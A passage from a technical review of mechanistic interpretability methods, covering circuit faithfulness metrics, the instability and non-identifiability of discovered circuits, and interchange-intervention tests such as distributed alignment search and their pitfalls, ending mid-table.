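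In 2024 Shi and colleagues turned three ideal criteria for a circuit into statistical tests: the circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, the behaviour should be confined to the circuit, and the circuit should contain no unnecessary parts. Among six published circuits, those that researchers had built into a network met the criteria, while those found in trained models met them to varying degrees. Zhang and Wang cite this work as a way to check circuits after a search, separately from checking the accuracy of the gradient estimates used to find them. Whether a circuit passes still depends on the prompts and the replacement values, and failing to detect a difference in a small sample doesn't prove that there is none.

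The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares search methods on the same models and tasks. One part covers circuits, and another covers methods for finding variables inside a model. The circuit part measures faithfulness at several circuit sizes and summarises it with two scores. The first rises as circuits recover more performance, and the second measures how far they are from matching the full model. Gradient methods and learned masks did best in the original comparison. GIM's average of 2.13, mentioned earlier, is a later result on the first score.

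A circuit can score above 1 because it can outperform the model it came from. Suppose the name movers contribute 5 to the logit difference and the negative name movers contribute −2, for a total of 3. A circuit with only the name movers would score 5/3, or 1.67. It would be better at the task than the model but a poor description of how the model works. GIM's lead on the first score therefore doesn't show that its circuits are closer to the model's mechanism.

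### What a high score leaves open

A high faithfulness score establishes that the circuit can produce most of the measured behaviour on the tested prompts when everything outside it is at its replacement values. Whether the model needs the circuit is a separate matter. For this, Barez and colleagues propose measuring *sufficiency* and *necessity* together, as part of their dimension of causal validity:

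sufficiency = score with everything outside the circuit replaced / full model's score

necessity = 1 − (score with the circuit replaced / full model's score)

In the example with two routes, a circuit containing only route A has a sufficiency of 1 but a necessity of 0. This combination indicates that something outside the circuit can take over. Calculating both takes little work because one experiment is the reverse of the other. However, the formulas don't subtract a baseline, so they can give scores above 1. If replacing the circuit changed the logit difference from 3 to −3, the necessity would be 2.

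Their third measure of causal validity, *specificity*, is the circuit's effect on the target behaviour divided by its total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. A circuit that changes the target score by 2 and one control score by 1 has a specificity of 0.67. If it also changed three more control scores by 1 each, its specificity would be 0.33, so the measure is hard to interpret without the list of controls.

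Each of the other dimensions in the framework has its own test. To test attribution faithfulness, researchers compare the scores that selected the edges with the effects of exact interventions on the same edges. To test completeness, they can count the prompts on which the circuit has a meaningful effect, since a good average may hide prompts that the model handles some other way. To test stability, they repeat the search with new random seeds, settings and paraphrases. To test human interpretability, they check whether reading the explanation helps people predict the model's behaviour on new prompts.

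Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may be arbitrary and that testing all five dimensions would take a lot of resources. They also say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, but cite no source for this figure.

None of these scores can correct for a measure that captures only part of the behaviour. A circuit that reproduces the logit difference, for example, explains only the choice between the right name and the giver's name. GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher probability than the giver's name in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentences, but the right name's average probability was only 49%. The preprint *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on its own version of the task, probably because the right name there had to be more probable than every other word.

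Wang and colleagues also used their circuit to predict a new error. If the model finds the right name by detecting which one appears twice, repeating both names should cause mistakes. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the usual prompts. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. The prediction was correct, but the S-inhibition heads now also attended to the second "Mary", which the team's account of the circuit did not cover.

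## Whether a second analyst would find the same circuit

Wang's team found their circuit with one set of prompts, one kind of ablation and one search method. A second team studying the same model might report a different circuit because its prompts made different edges look important, or because it chose other, equally defensible settings. Several circuits might also account for the behaviour equally well. A larger sample reduces disagreement that comes from sampling, and shared settings remove disagreement that comes from method, but neither makes the answer unique if many circuits fit the evidence.

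Researchers usually compare two circuits by their *Jaccard index*, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges between them. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 70, they have 130 distinct edges, so the index is 70/130, or 0.54. For circuits of equal size, the index is lower than the fraction of each circuit's edges that the other shares (0.70 in this example), unless the circuits are identical or share no edges.

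### Drawing a new sample of prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats the search for a circuit as a problem in statistics. The quantity to be estimated is each edge's average patching effect over all prompts of a given kind. The analyst estimates it from a sample of those prompts, then applies a selection rule that keeps the edges with the largest estimates.

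An edge's effect varies a lot between prompts. With exact patching in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of the effect was often about half its mean. With EAP's gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts leaves a standard error of 10% of the mean. This is accurate enough to separate a strong edge from one with a negligible effect, but not to rank two edges whose true effects differ by 5%. Because the selection rule keeps only edges above a cut-off, a small error can change whether an edge near the cut-off enters the circuit.

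The team drew 100 new datasets from each original one by sampling its prompts with replacement (a *bootstrap*), and repeated the whole search on each. Across three tasks and three models, the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges. The average was higher for newly generated datasets (0.790) and for paraphrased prompts (0.799). The paraphrasing tests left out subject–verb agreement, so these averages don't show that rewording prompts changes a circuit less than resampling them does.

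Some of this instability comes from the gradient estimates and not from the model. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by its average gradient. In their June 2026 preprint *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher propose CEAP, which multiplies the activation's change at each step by the gradient at that step and adds the results. Suppose an activation rises by 0.1 in a first step, where its gradient is 4, and by 0.9 in a second step, where its gradient is 0. EAP-IG gives it a score of 1 × 2 = 2, although most of the change happened where the gradient was 0. CEAP gives it 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.4. When Wu and colleagues ran both methods on separate samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

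### Bad scores on single prompts

A circuit with good average faithfulness can score terribly on particular prompts, as Miller and colleagues pointed out in 2024. This might suggest that the circuit lacks edges which those prompts need. Wu and colleagues trace most of the extreme scores to a small denominator, which also makes patching effects unreliable when the clean and corrupted scores are close:

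unfaithfulness = |1 − circuit's effect / model's effect|

Each effect is the change in the score between the corrupted and the clean prompt. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.11, the unfaithfulness is 10, although the two effects differ by only 0.1.

One subject–verb prompt in GPT-2 Small reached an unfaithfulness of about 20. The researchers had built the circuit for that prompt alone, so averaging over other prompts can't explain the score. The extreme scores generally came from prompts on which the full model's effect was close to zero, and on those prompts the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller than elsewhere. A paper that reports wide variation between prompts should therefore also give the gap before it is divided by the full model's effect. Wu and colleagues also found correlational evidence that a weak effect tends to be spread over more edges, so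 that a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of it.

### Rewording the task

Circuits also vary with the wording of a task, and this variation is harder to dismiss. Wu and colleagues built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 Small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping heavily within each group and hardly at all between them. Since nobody can list every template, the team doubts that a complete circuit for a task can be found. But low overlap does not prove that the model computes the answer differently, so it helps to test whether a circuit found on one wording works on another.

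In the May preprint *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each of 32 variants of four tasks, then tested each circuit on the other variants. The variants of the name task included a third person, a passive sentence, and labels such as "Person X" in place of names.

A small drop in faithfulness could be due to the choice of test prompts, so they estimated a *noise floor* for each variant. They resampled its 200 test prompts twice, measured the same circuit's faithfulness on both samples, and repeated this 2,000 times. The noise floor is the 95th percentile of the absolute differences between the two measurements. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer only if its faithfulness on the other variant was lower than that of the variant's own circuit by more than the larger of the two noise floors.

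On "Person X" prompts in GPT-2 Small, for example, the circuit for those prompts had a faithfulness of 83%, while the circuit for ordinary names had 56%. This shortfall of 27 points is far above the floor of 4. The shortfall in the other direction was 13 points, so neither circuit could replace the other. Of the 136 pairs of variants tested across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither.

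Rai and colleagues base their case for distinct mechanisms mainly on those seven pairs, because a one-way transfer might only mean that one variant needs everything the other needs, plus something more. Even for the seven, the noise floor is probably too low. It accounts for variation in the test prompts but keeps the circuit fixed, although circuits also change with the prompts used to discover them. When the team searched separately on two halves of the same variant's data, the circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.58, compared with 0.026 for random sets of the same size. A fairer floor would include the loss from using a circuit found on the other half.

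Edge overlap was a poor guide to whether a circuit would transfer. The median overlap index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way.

A search can also return one circuit where there are two mechanisms. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for addition was useless for recalling which object is in which box, and the box circuit was nearly as bad at addition. Yet a circuit found on an equal mixture of both tasks had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as good as each task's own circuit. Two analysts could both find this mixed circuit and wrongly describe it as one mechanism. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts by their edge scores before searching. This separated the variants in all seven of the clearest cases, but for the other pairs it did not consistently do better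 than random grouping.

### Changing the settings

In 2024 Miller and colleagues examined how researchers use ablation to measure a circuit's faithfulness. According to later summaries of the study, the scores changed considerably with seemingly unimportant details of the ablation, so a score reflected the researcher's choices as well as the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues found that the circuits themselves change too. They applied two variants of EAP-IG to a version of Llama 3.2 1B. The variants combined scores across prompts differently and used different replacement values, and the circuits they found for the later-year task had an index of 0.086. The figures for the name task look just as bad, but those circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Their disagreement is therefore weak evidence about whether working circuits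 would agree.

Settings can also determine whether a method finds a working circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a June 2026 preprint about a copying task, Makou, Niu and colleagues limited EAP-IG to circuits as small as those from ACDC. In the larger models, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79–99%.

### An experiment with 15,840 analyses

These studies mostly change one or two settings at a time. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), an August preprint, varies seven together. Its motive is the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to file documentation of how those systems work. A circuit is poor evidence for such a filing if a second competent analyst would find an incompatible one.

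Mahale took every option from a published implementation. The seven choices were the search objective, the ablation, the contrasting prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed used to pick the prompts. All the analyses studied the name task in GPT-2 Small. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of where most of it lay (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed).

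The *flip rate* is the probability that two different analyses produce different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

N is the number of analyses, n is the number that produced a given statement, and the sum runs over all statements. If ten analyses split 5, 3 and 2, the sum is 5×4 + 3×2 + 2×1 = 28 and N(N − 1) is 90, so F = 1 − 28/90 = 0.69. Two analyses chosen at random disagree 69% of the time, even though half of the ten produced the same statement.

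Of the 15,840 analyses that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit and therefore a statement. The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41.1% of the analyses, and "late layers, sparse" for 28.5%. Requiring everyone to use the same evaluation metric lowered the flip rate to 59.4%. Fixing any other single choice lowered it less.

The median Jaccard index between two circuits was 4%, partly because the circuits differed in size. About 18% of the pairs consist of a circuit with 10 edges and one with 10,000. Even if the large circuit contained all of the small one, their index would be 0.1%. Size also affects the statements. The name circuit runs from early heads that detect a repeated name to late heads that copy the other name. A small circuit could lie mostly at the late end of that mechanism and a large one mostly at the early end. The two most common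 statements, which Mahale regards as contradictory, may therefore be partial descriptions of one mechanism, though either would mislead a regulator who took it for a full description.

The flip rate is therefore more informative when the statement doesn't mention size and only circuits with the same number of edges are compared. It is then 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits under the same conditions. Circuits found by the searches thus agree more often than random ones, but two analysts with equally large circuits would still disagree about the main location more than a quarter of the time.

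That average covers very different cases. The next table gives flip rates at particular sizes, for statements that include the size class.

| Edges in the circuit | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

A random set of 1,000 edges touches every head and MLP layer in GPT-2 Small, so it always produces the same statement and its perfect stability is trivial. The discovered circuits also produce consistent statements at 5,000 edges, and including these very large circuits lowers the average flip rate to 27.1%. Researchers usually want circuits with about 1–2% of the edges, or 325 to 650 in this model, where the flip rate is closer to 43%.

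Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run and reports results that complicate the headline finding, which makes the study more trustworthy. Its scope is still narrow, with one author, one small model and one task. A replication on Pythia 160M was planned but had not been run when the preprint appeared. The rule for choosing a circuit's size found no acceptable circuit in 52.3% of the analyses, which were dropped. Almost none of these used comprehensiveness, a metric that measures the damage from removing the circuit, but 78% of the analyses using sufficiency were lost. As a result, comprehensiveness supplied just over half of the results instead of the planned quarter.

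The experiment gives every combination of settings the same weight, but researchers tend to copy each other's defaults, so 73.2% is not the chance that two real analysts would disagree either. Some disagreement is also legitimate, because changing the contrasting prompt changes the causal question. But readers can't see that difference if a paper reports "the circuit" without naming the settings.

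### When several circuits are equally right

Even with unlimited prompts and agreed settings, more than one circuit might meet the criteria for a good circuit, a problem called *non-identifiability*. Instability does not prove non-identifiability, since sampling noise can also cause it. The best evidence comes from networks small enough for researchers to check every possible circuit.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time.

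They then looked for logic gates that matched the activity of each circuit's neurons. A network can compute XOR in more than one way. For example, it could compute "A or B" and exclude the case where both are true, or it could compute "A without B" and "B without A" and combine them. On average, each of the 85 circuits was consistent with about 536 different assignments of gates to neurons.

Working in the opposite direction didn't produce a unique explanation either. The team proposed two algorithms, then searched for neurons whose values could be swapped between inputs with the same effect as swapping an algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

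As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

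These counts overstate the number of serious rivals. A circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right outputs, so adding an unnecessary neuron to a working circuit could produce another perfect one. Tests of completeness and minimality would probably eliminate many of the 85. The large number of gate assignments is more troubling, because many of them describe different computations in the same neurons. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why, though they do not claim that language models must have it. They also accept that someone with purely practical aims may not need a unique circuit.

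### Different circuits, same computation

Several circuits may also be samples of one mechanism, which would make disagreement about edges much less serious. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. They divided words into four bands by how common they were in the training data, added a mixed control group, and ran ACDC three times per group on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

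In Pythia 1.4B, two circuits found for words in the same frequency band differed almost as much as two from different bands, with an average Jaccard index of 0.385 within bands and 0.366 across them. Word frequency therefore explains little of the difference between the circuits found for rare and common words, which at first seemed to show that the model had a separate circuit for each.

The team then looked at edges that appeared only in one band's circuits. If these edges were specialised, adding them to the edges common to all bands should help mainly on their own band. For example, if adding the rare-word edges raised accuracy by 50 points on rare words and 45 points on the other bands, the benefit to the other bands would be 90% as large. The measured ratios ranged from 81% to 97%, and only 1–2% of these edges reappeared in all three runs. Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference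 *phantom specialization*. They also report that edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest.

The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In Pythia 1.4B, those found on rarer words were right 92% of the time on common words, but those found on common words were right only 72% of the time on rarer words. The team attributes this to the rare-word circuits being larger. Their tests also could not detect specialisation at particular token positions or among features inside a head.

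Mahale used a measure from the same work to check whether the name-task circuits were equivalent in this way, comparing which prompts each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, so they agreed little more than chance would produce. (Two circuits that are each right on 70% of prompts, with unrelated errors, agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%.) Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

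This result is weaker than it looks. A third of the sample consists of the smallest circuits, which have 10 edges and were right only about half the time. If a verdict depends on which of the two names scores higher, that is chance accuracy, and two circuits performing at chance make unrelated errors whatever their mechanisms. At the other extreme, accuracy reached 95%, and the few remaining errors may have been close calls that any small change to the circuit would reverse. A better test would take only circuits that reproduce the model well, apply the same intervention to each, and compare their logits. Until then, the copying result supports equivalence when the search method and threshold stay the same, but the name task doesn't settle whether equivalence survives a change of method.

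### Checks to ask for

A paper that presents a circuit should report how much of it survives resampling. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. At that level, two circuits of equal size share about 89% of their edges. Most circuits in their study would fall below this minimum. If a circuit falls short, an analyst can keep only the edges that appear in most runs. Makou and colleagues did this across three runs and gained about 5 percentage points of accuracy.

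Analysts should also report the result under other defensible settings and count the failed runs. Mahale proposes that they declare the settings in advance, cite a source for each, and publish the share of analyses that support the most common conclusion. Analysts could game this by declaring only settings they know agree, so a reviewer should be able to add some. The reader should also know which edges the faithfulness test left intact, because some tests keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. In the copying task, this raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

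Finally, the analyst should put random circuits of the same size through the same tests. Each of the 75 copying circuits outscored 100 random ones, but the random circuits were easy to beat because their edges did not have to connect to one another. The analyst should also compare the conclusions drawn from the circuits, as well as their scores. In Mahale's study, every random circuit of 1,000 edges led to the same statement about GPT-2 Small, so analysts could agree on that statement without any of them having found the mechanism.

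## Testing whether a subspace carries a named variable

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter but not what they store, even if every analyst finds the same circuit. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and corrupting part of its second layer makes the answer wrong. That part might store the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of the last two, or just one of the numbers. To decide between these possibilities, a researcher has to predict what the output will change to, not just that it will change.

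### Comparing the network with a small program

Researchers get such a prediction by writing their hypothesis as a program. One program for adding X, Y and Z is:

S = X + Y

output = S + Z

The hypothesis is that a particular part of the network carries the intermediate sum S. To test it, the researcher takes a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), and a source input, such as (4, 5, 2). In the program, replacing the base's S with the source's S of 9 gives an output of 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, the researcher copies the activation of the proposed part from the source run into the base run. This matched pair of swaps is an *interchange intervention*, and each hypothesis predicts a different output:

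| What the part carries | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| X + Y | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Y + Z | 1 + 7 = 8 |
| X alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| Nothing the answer depends on | 6, as before |

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the general theory behind this test. They point out that we already know every low-level causal fact about a network, because we have its weights. What we lack is a description that people can understand and that has the same causal behaviour. A program is a *causal abstraction* of a network if, for a stated matching of its variables to parts of the network,

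translation of (network after an intervention) = program after the translated intervention

This has to hold for every input and every intervention that the matching covers. Researchers can test only a sample, so they report the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), which is the share of swaps where the network gives the program's answer. Here are four invented trials for the sum S:

| Base | Source | Program's answer | Network's answer | Match |
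|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 2) | 12 | 12 | Yes |
| (2, 2, 5) | (1, 0, 4) | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| (3, 1, 1) | (2, 6, 0) | 9 | 9 | Yes |
| (0, 4, 2) | (3, 3, 3) | 8 | 6 | No |

The IIA is 3/4, or 75%. How good that is depends on the trials. If S were the same in the base and the source, the program's answer would not change, so swapping an irrelevant part of the network would count as a match. In a task with two equally common answers, guessing gives an IIA of 50%.

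Finding the right part to swap is hard when the program's variables don't line up with neurons.

### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a network that computes "P and Q". The network has two hidden neurons, whose values are the two inputs (1 for true, 0 for false) rotated by 20 degrees. It outputs "true" if these values add up to more than 1.8.

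With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), swapping in the source's P makes P and Q both true, so the program outputs "true". In the network, the hidden values are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Swapping the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94), which sum to 1.54, so the network wrongly outputs "false". If the researcher first undoes the rotation, the first coordinate is exactly P. Swapping that coordinate and rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28), which sum to 1.88, so the network outputs "true".

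In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns it:

1. Choose a program, a layer, and a number of dimensions k for the variable.
2. Start with some rotation R, and assign the first k coordinates of the rotated activation Rh to the variable.
3. Run a base and a source input, swap those k coordinates, and rotate back. With D as the matrix that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, the new activation is

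   h_new = R⁻¹[(I − D)Rh_base + DRh_source]

4. Let the rest of the network run from h_new, and compute the loss, −log p(program's answer), averaged over many pairs.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to lower the loss, leaving the network's own weights fixed.
6. Fix R and measure the IIA on new pairs.

The last step is essential because R can have many parameters. A rotation of 16 dimensions has 120, while a rotation of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations has 294,528. In their two main experiments, Geiger and colleagues trained the smaller rotation on 640,000 pairs and the larger on at most 24,000, so the larger could much more easily fit chance patterns in its training pairs. Their main tables give IIA on the training pairs, although they also tracked it on unseen ones.

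The first experiment used a small network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or neither does. For (A, A, B, B) the answer is "true", and for (A, B, C, C) it is "false". A program that computes the two equalities separately reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer, while the best match from a search over groups of neurons reached 60%. A program that stores the first object scored about 50%, which is chance.

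In the second experiment, a version of BERT judged whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word, as "in a taxi" implies "in a car". DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation, trained inside that subspace, split it into parts for the identities of the two words, with an IIA of about 97%. The subspace apparently stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

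In the addition example, if a subspace holds X and Y separately, swapping both has the same effect as swapping their sum S, and the output is 12 either way. A perfect score for S therefore doesn't show that the network has added X and Y by that point. One has to check whether a smaller subspace carries X alone. A similar check on the equality network found no part that carried the identity of the first object.

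### Boundless DAS and later work

With DAS, the researcher has to try different subspace sizes k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. A mask gives each rotated coordinate a value between 0 and 1, which is the share taken from the source, and the rest comes from the base. If a coordinate is 2 in the base and 7 in the source, a mask value of 0.8 makes it 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 7 = 6. The paper used this method to look for causal mechanisms in Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

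The preprint *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) returned to that experimental setting and found that the swapped activations differed measurably from those the model produces on ordinary inputs. An extra term in the training loss reduced the difference without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. Such differences matter because a subspace patch can succeed through directions that are dormant on ordinary inputs.

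### When the map is too flexible

A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Geiger and colleagues noted that any invertible, differentiable map would do in principle. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

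1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different activations, so no information about the input is lost.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the program's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

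To see roughly why, suppose the adding network never computes X + Y. By the second assumption, its activation still identifies all three inputs, so a flexible map can compute X + Y, put the result in one coordinate, and keep everything else in the others. After the swap, that coordinate is 9 while the others still identify the base input (1, 2, 3), so the program's answer is 9 + 3 = 12. The inverse map then only has to convert this combination into an activation that makes the network output 12, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. The same construction works for Y + Z, because the map does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

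The proof doesn't show that anyone can learn such a map from data, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train a reversible neural network as the map. On the equality task, linear maps scored much lower in the third layer than in the first, but the non-linear map scored close to 100% in every layer. It also scored above 80% on networks with random weights, although this figure is the best of five runs.

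They then tested Pythia language models on sentences like the Mary and John prompt. The variable was whether the giver was the first or the second person named. With the non-linear map, IIA was 100% for untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. For the largest model, a sufficiently complex map scored nearly 100% throughout training, although the model did not begin to learn the task until about step 3,000.

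In the most informative experiment, the researchers knew which algorithm the networks used because they had trained them to follow it. The task combines three yes-or-no facts, and the programs "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)" always give the same answer.

| Network trained to follow | Program tested | IIA, linear map | IIA, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | The same | about 100% | about 100% |
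| (A and B) or (B and C) | B and (A or C) | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| B and (A or C) | The same | about 100% | about 100% |
| B and (A or C) | (A and B) or (B and C) | about 65% | about 100% |

The linear map, but not the non-linear one, distinguished the right program from the wrong one. A perfect score alone is therefore no reason to prefer the right explanation if a map can also reach that score with the wrong program or with a network that has never learned the task.

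Even the non-linear map could not learn every alignment. On the equality task, its accuracy stayed near 50% for the program that stores the first object. It could fit 1,000 training pairs almost perfectly but not 1.28 million, so it probably lacked the capacity to represent the function that the proof describes.

### What could make a score informative

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. This assumes that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace, a form of the linear representation hypothesis. If it doesn't, DAS may miss a variable that the network uses. The results in the table support the restriction. So does the linear map's score on the largest Pythia model, which rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read this as support for linear representations but say they cannot justify the inference formally.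 The linear map's score also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the map may have been doing part of the task itself.

A linear map can also succeed by chance if the network is wide enough. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks with 16 input dimensions. DAS couldn't raise IIA in the small networks, but IIA increased once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. They concluded that DAS can't construct new behaviour from random structure, although their results support this better for the small networks than for the large ones. The activations of today's language models have thousands of dimensions, so requiring the map to be linear is not enough to rule out chance success.

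Another reply is to require the map to work on new kinds of input. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with names that did not appear in training, the non-linear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model it still scored 100%, and the linear map did reasonably well. The test relies on the model encoding a variable the same way whatever the details of the input, so that one subspace records the giver's position for both Mary and Alice. A model that handled rare names differently would fail the test even if it used the variable.

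I think every DAS study should include a test of this kind, but it doesn't solve the problem of rival programs. In the experiment with known algorithms, the non-linear map reached those scores on held-out inputs even for the wrong program. Perhaps a trained network represents the facts in such a convenient form that a map can learn a general rule for computing variables the network never uses.

Researchers can also compare the trained network's score with a random network's, as they can for SAEs. Interpreting the gap as evidence of a variable assumes that training put the variable there and that random weights don't already provide it. But training changes other things that affect the search. The trained Pythia models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task, scored lower than their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that training had concentrated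 those models' activations in a few directions, which made the information harder for the map to extract. A high score on the random network counts against the result more strongly than a low score supports it. A network trained to follow a rival program is a better control when it is feasible to make one.

The last reply is to justify the restriction with a theory of how networks encode information. Huang and Hahn (2025) propose one based on which features can occur together, in the preprint *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*. Superposition works best for features that rarely occur together, and some never do. For example, the subject of a sentence can't be both Alice and Bob. In their theory, a group of such mutually exclusive features would share a subspace, perpendicular to those of other groups, and would behave like the possible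 values of one variable. When Huang and Hahn trained a toy network to compress two such groups of 20 features into 12 dimensions, it placed them in two perpendicular subspaces.

This would explain why a rotation is the right kind of map, but it assumes that features fall into groups, where features in the same group never occur together and features in different groups occur independently. Many features don't fit this pattern. For example, "French text" and "text about cooking" can occur together, but they aren't necessarily independent.

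Huang and Hahn also use the theory to find subspaces without proposing a variable first. Their method searches for a rotation in which, within each subspace, every activation has another one close by. In five tests based on known circuits in GPT-2 Small, they changed one piece of information in the input and measured how far the effect of patching was concentrated in a few subspaces. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation, on a scale where 0 means the effect is evenly spread and values near 1 mean it is concentrated in one subspace. Unlike IIA, this score doesn't measure whether the network's output matches a program's answer after a swap. But because the rotation is found without using a program's answers, it can't be fitted to them, so a high IIA for one of these subspaces would be stronger evidence than the same score from DAS.

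## Checking that an intervention used the model's normal mechanism

A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) shows that swapping the activations in a subspace changes the output as a program predicts, but not that the network produces its ordinary answers in the same way. Later layers may respond to the swapped activations through a pathway that ordinary inputs don't activate, and the output can still match the prediction exactly.

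### The right output from two unrelated units

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that copies a number x from input to output through three hidden units:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The unit h₁ tracks the input but is *causally disconnected* because its outgoing weight is 0. The unit h₂ is *dormant*, meaning that it is 0 on every input but would affect the output if it were nonzero. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

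Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).

| Part swapped in from the source | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, an activation's position along the direction is its dot product with (1, 1, 0)/√2, which is 1/√2 for the base and 5/√2 for the source. The patch adds the difference, 4/√2, times the direction, which raises both h₁ and h₂ by 2. The change in h₁ has no effect on the output, but h₂ has a weight of 2, so the output rises by 4, from 1 to 5.

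The patch works because h₁ differs between the two inputs and h₂ can change the output, although neither unit does both. It gives the predicted output for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%. DAS is likely to find directions like this one because it searches for directions that give the predicted output when patched.

### The same effect in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in the Mary and John task. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the position of the repeated name, and the name movers, which use that signal. Wang's team had found that this MLP contributes very little.

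The layer has 3,072 neurons, and a weight matrix converts their activations into a 768-dimensional output. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations therefore have no effect on the output. These dimensions form the matrix's *null space*.

The researchers used DAS to find one direction for name position among the MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched each direction again without its null-space part. The residual stream has no exact null space here, so they removed the part that does not affect the name movers' queries. In the table, a fall of 100% means the model no longer favours either name on average.

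| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers that changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
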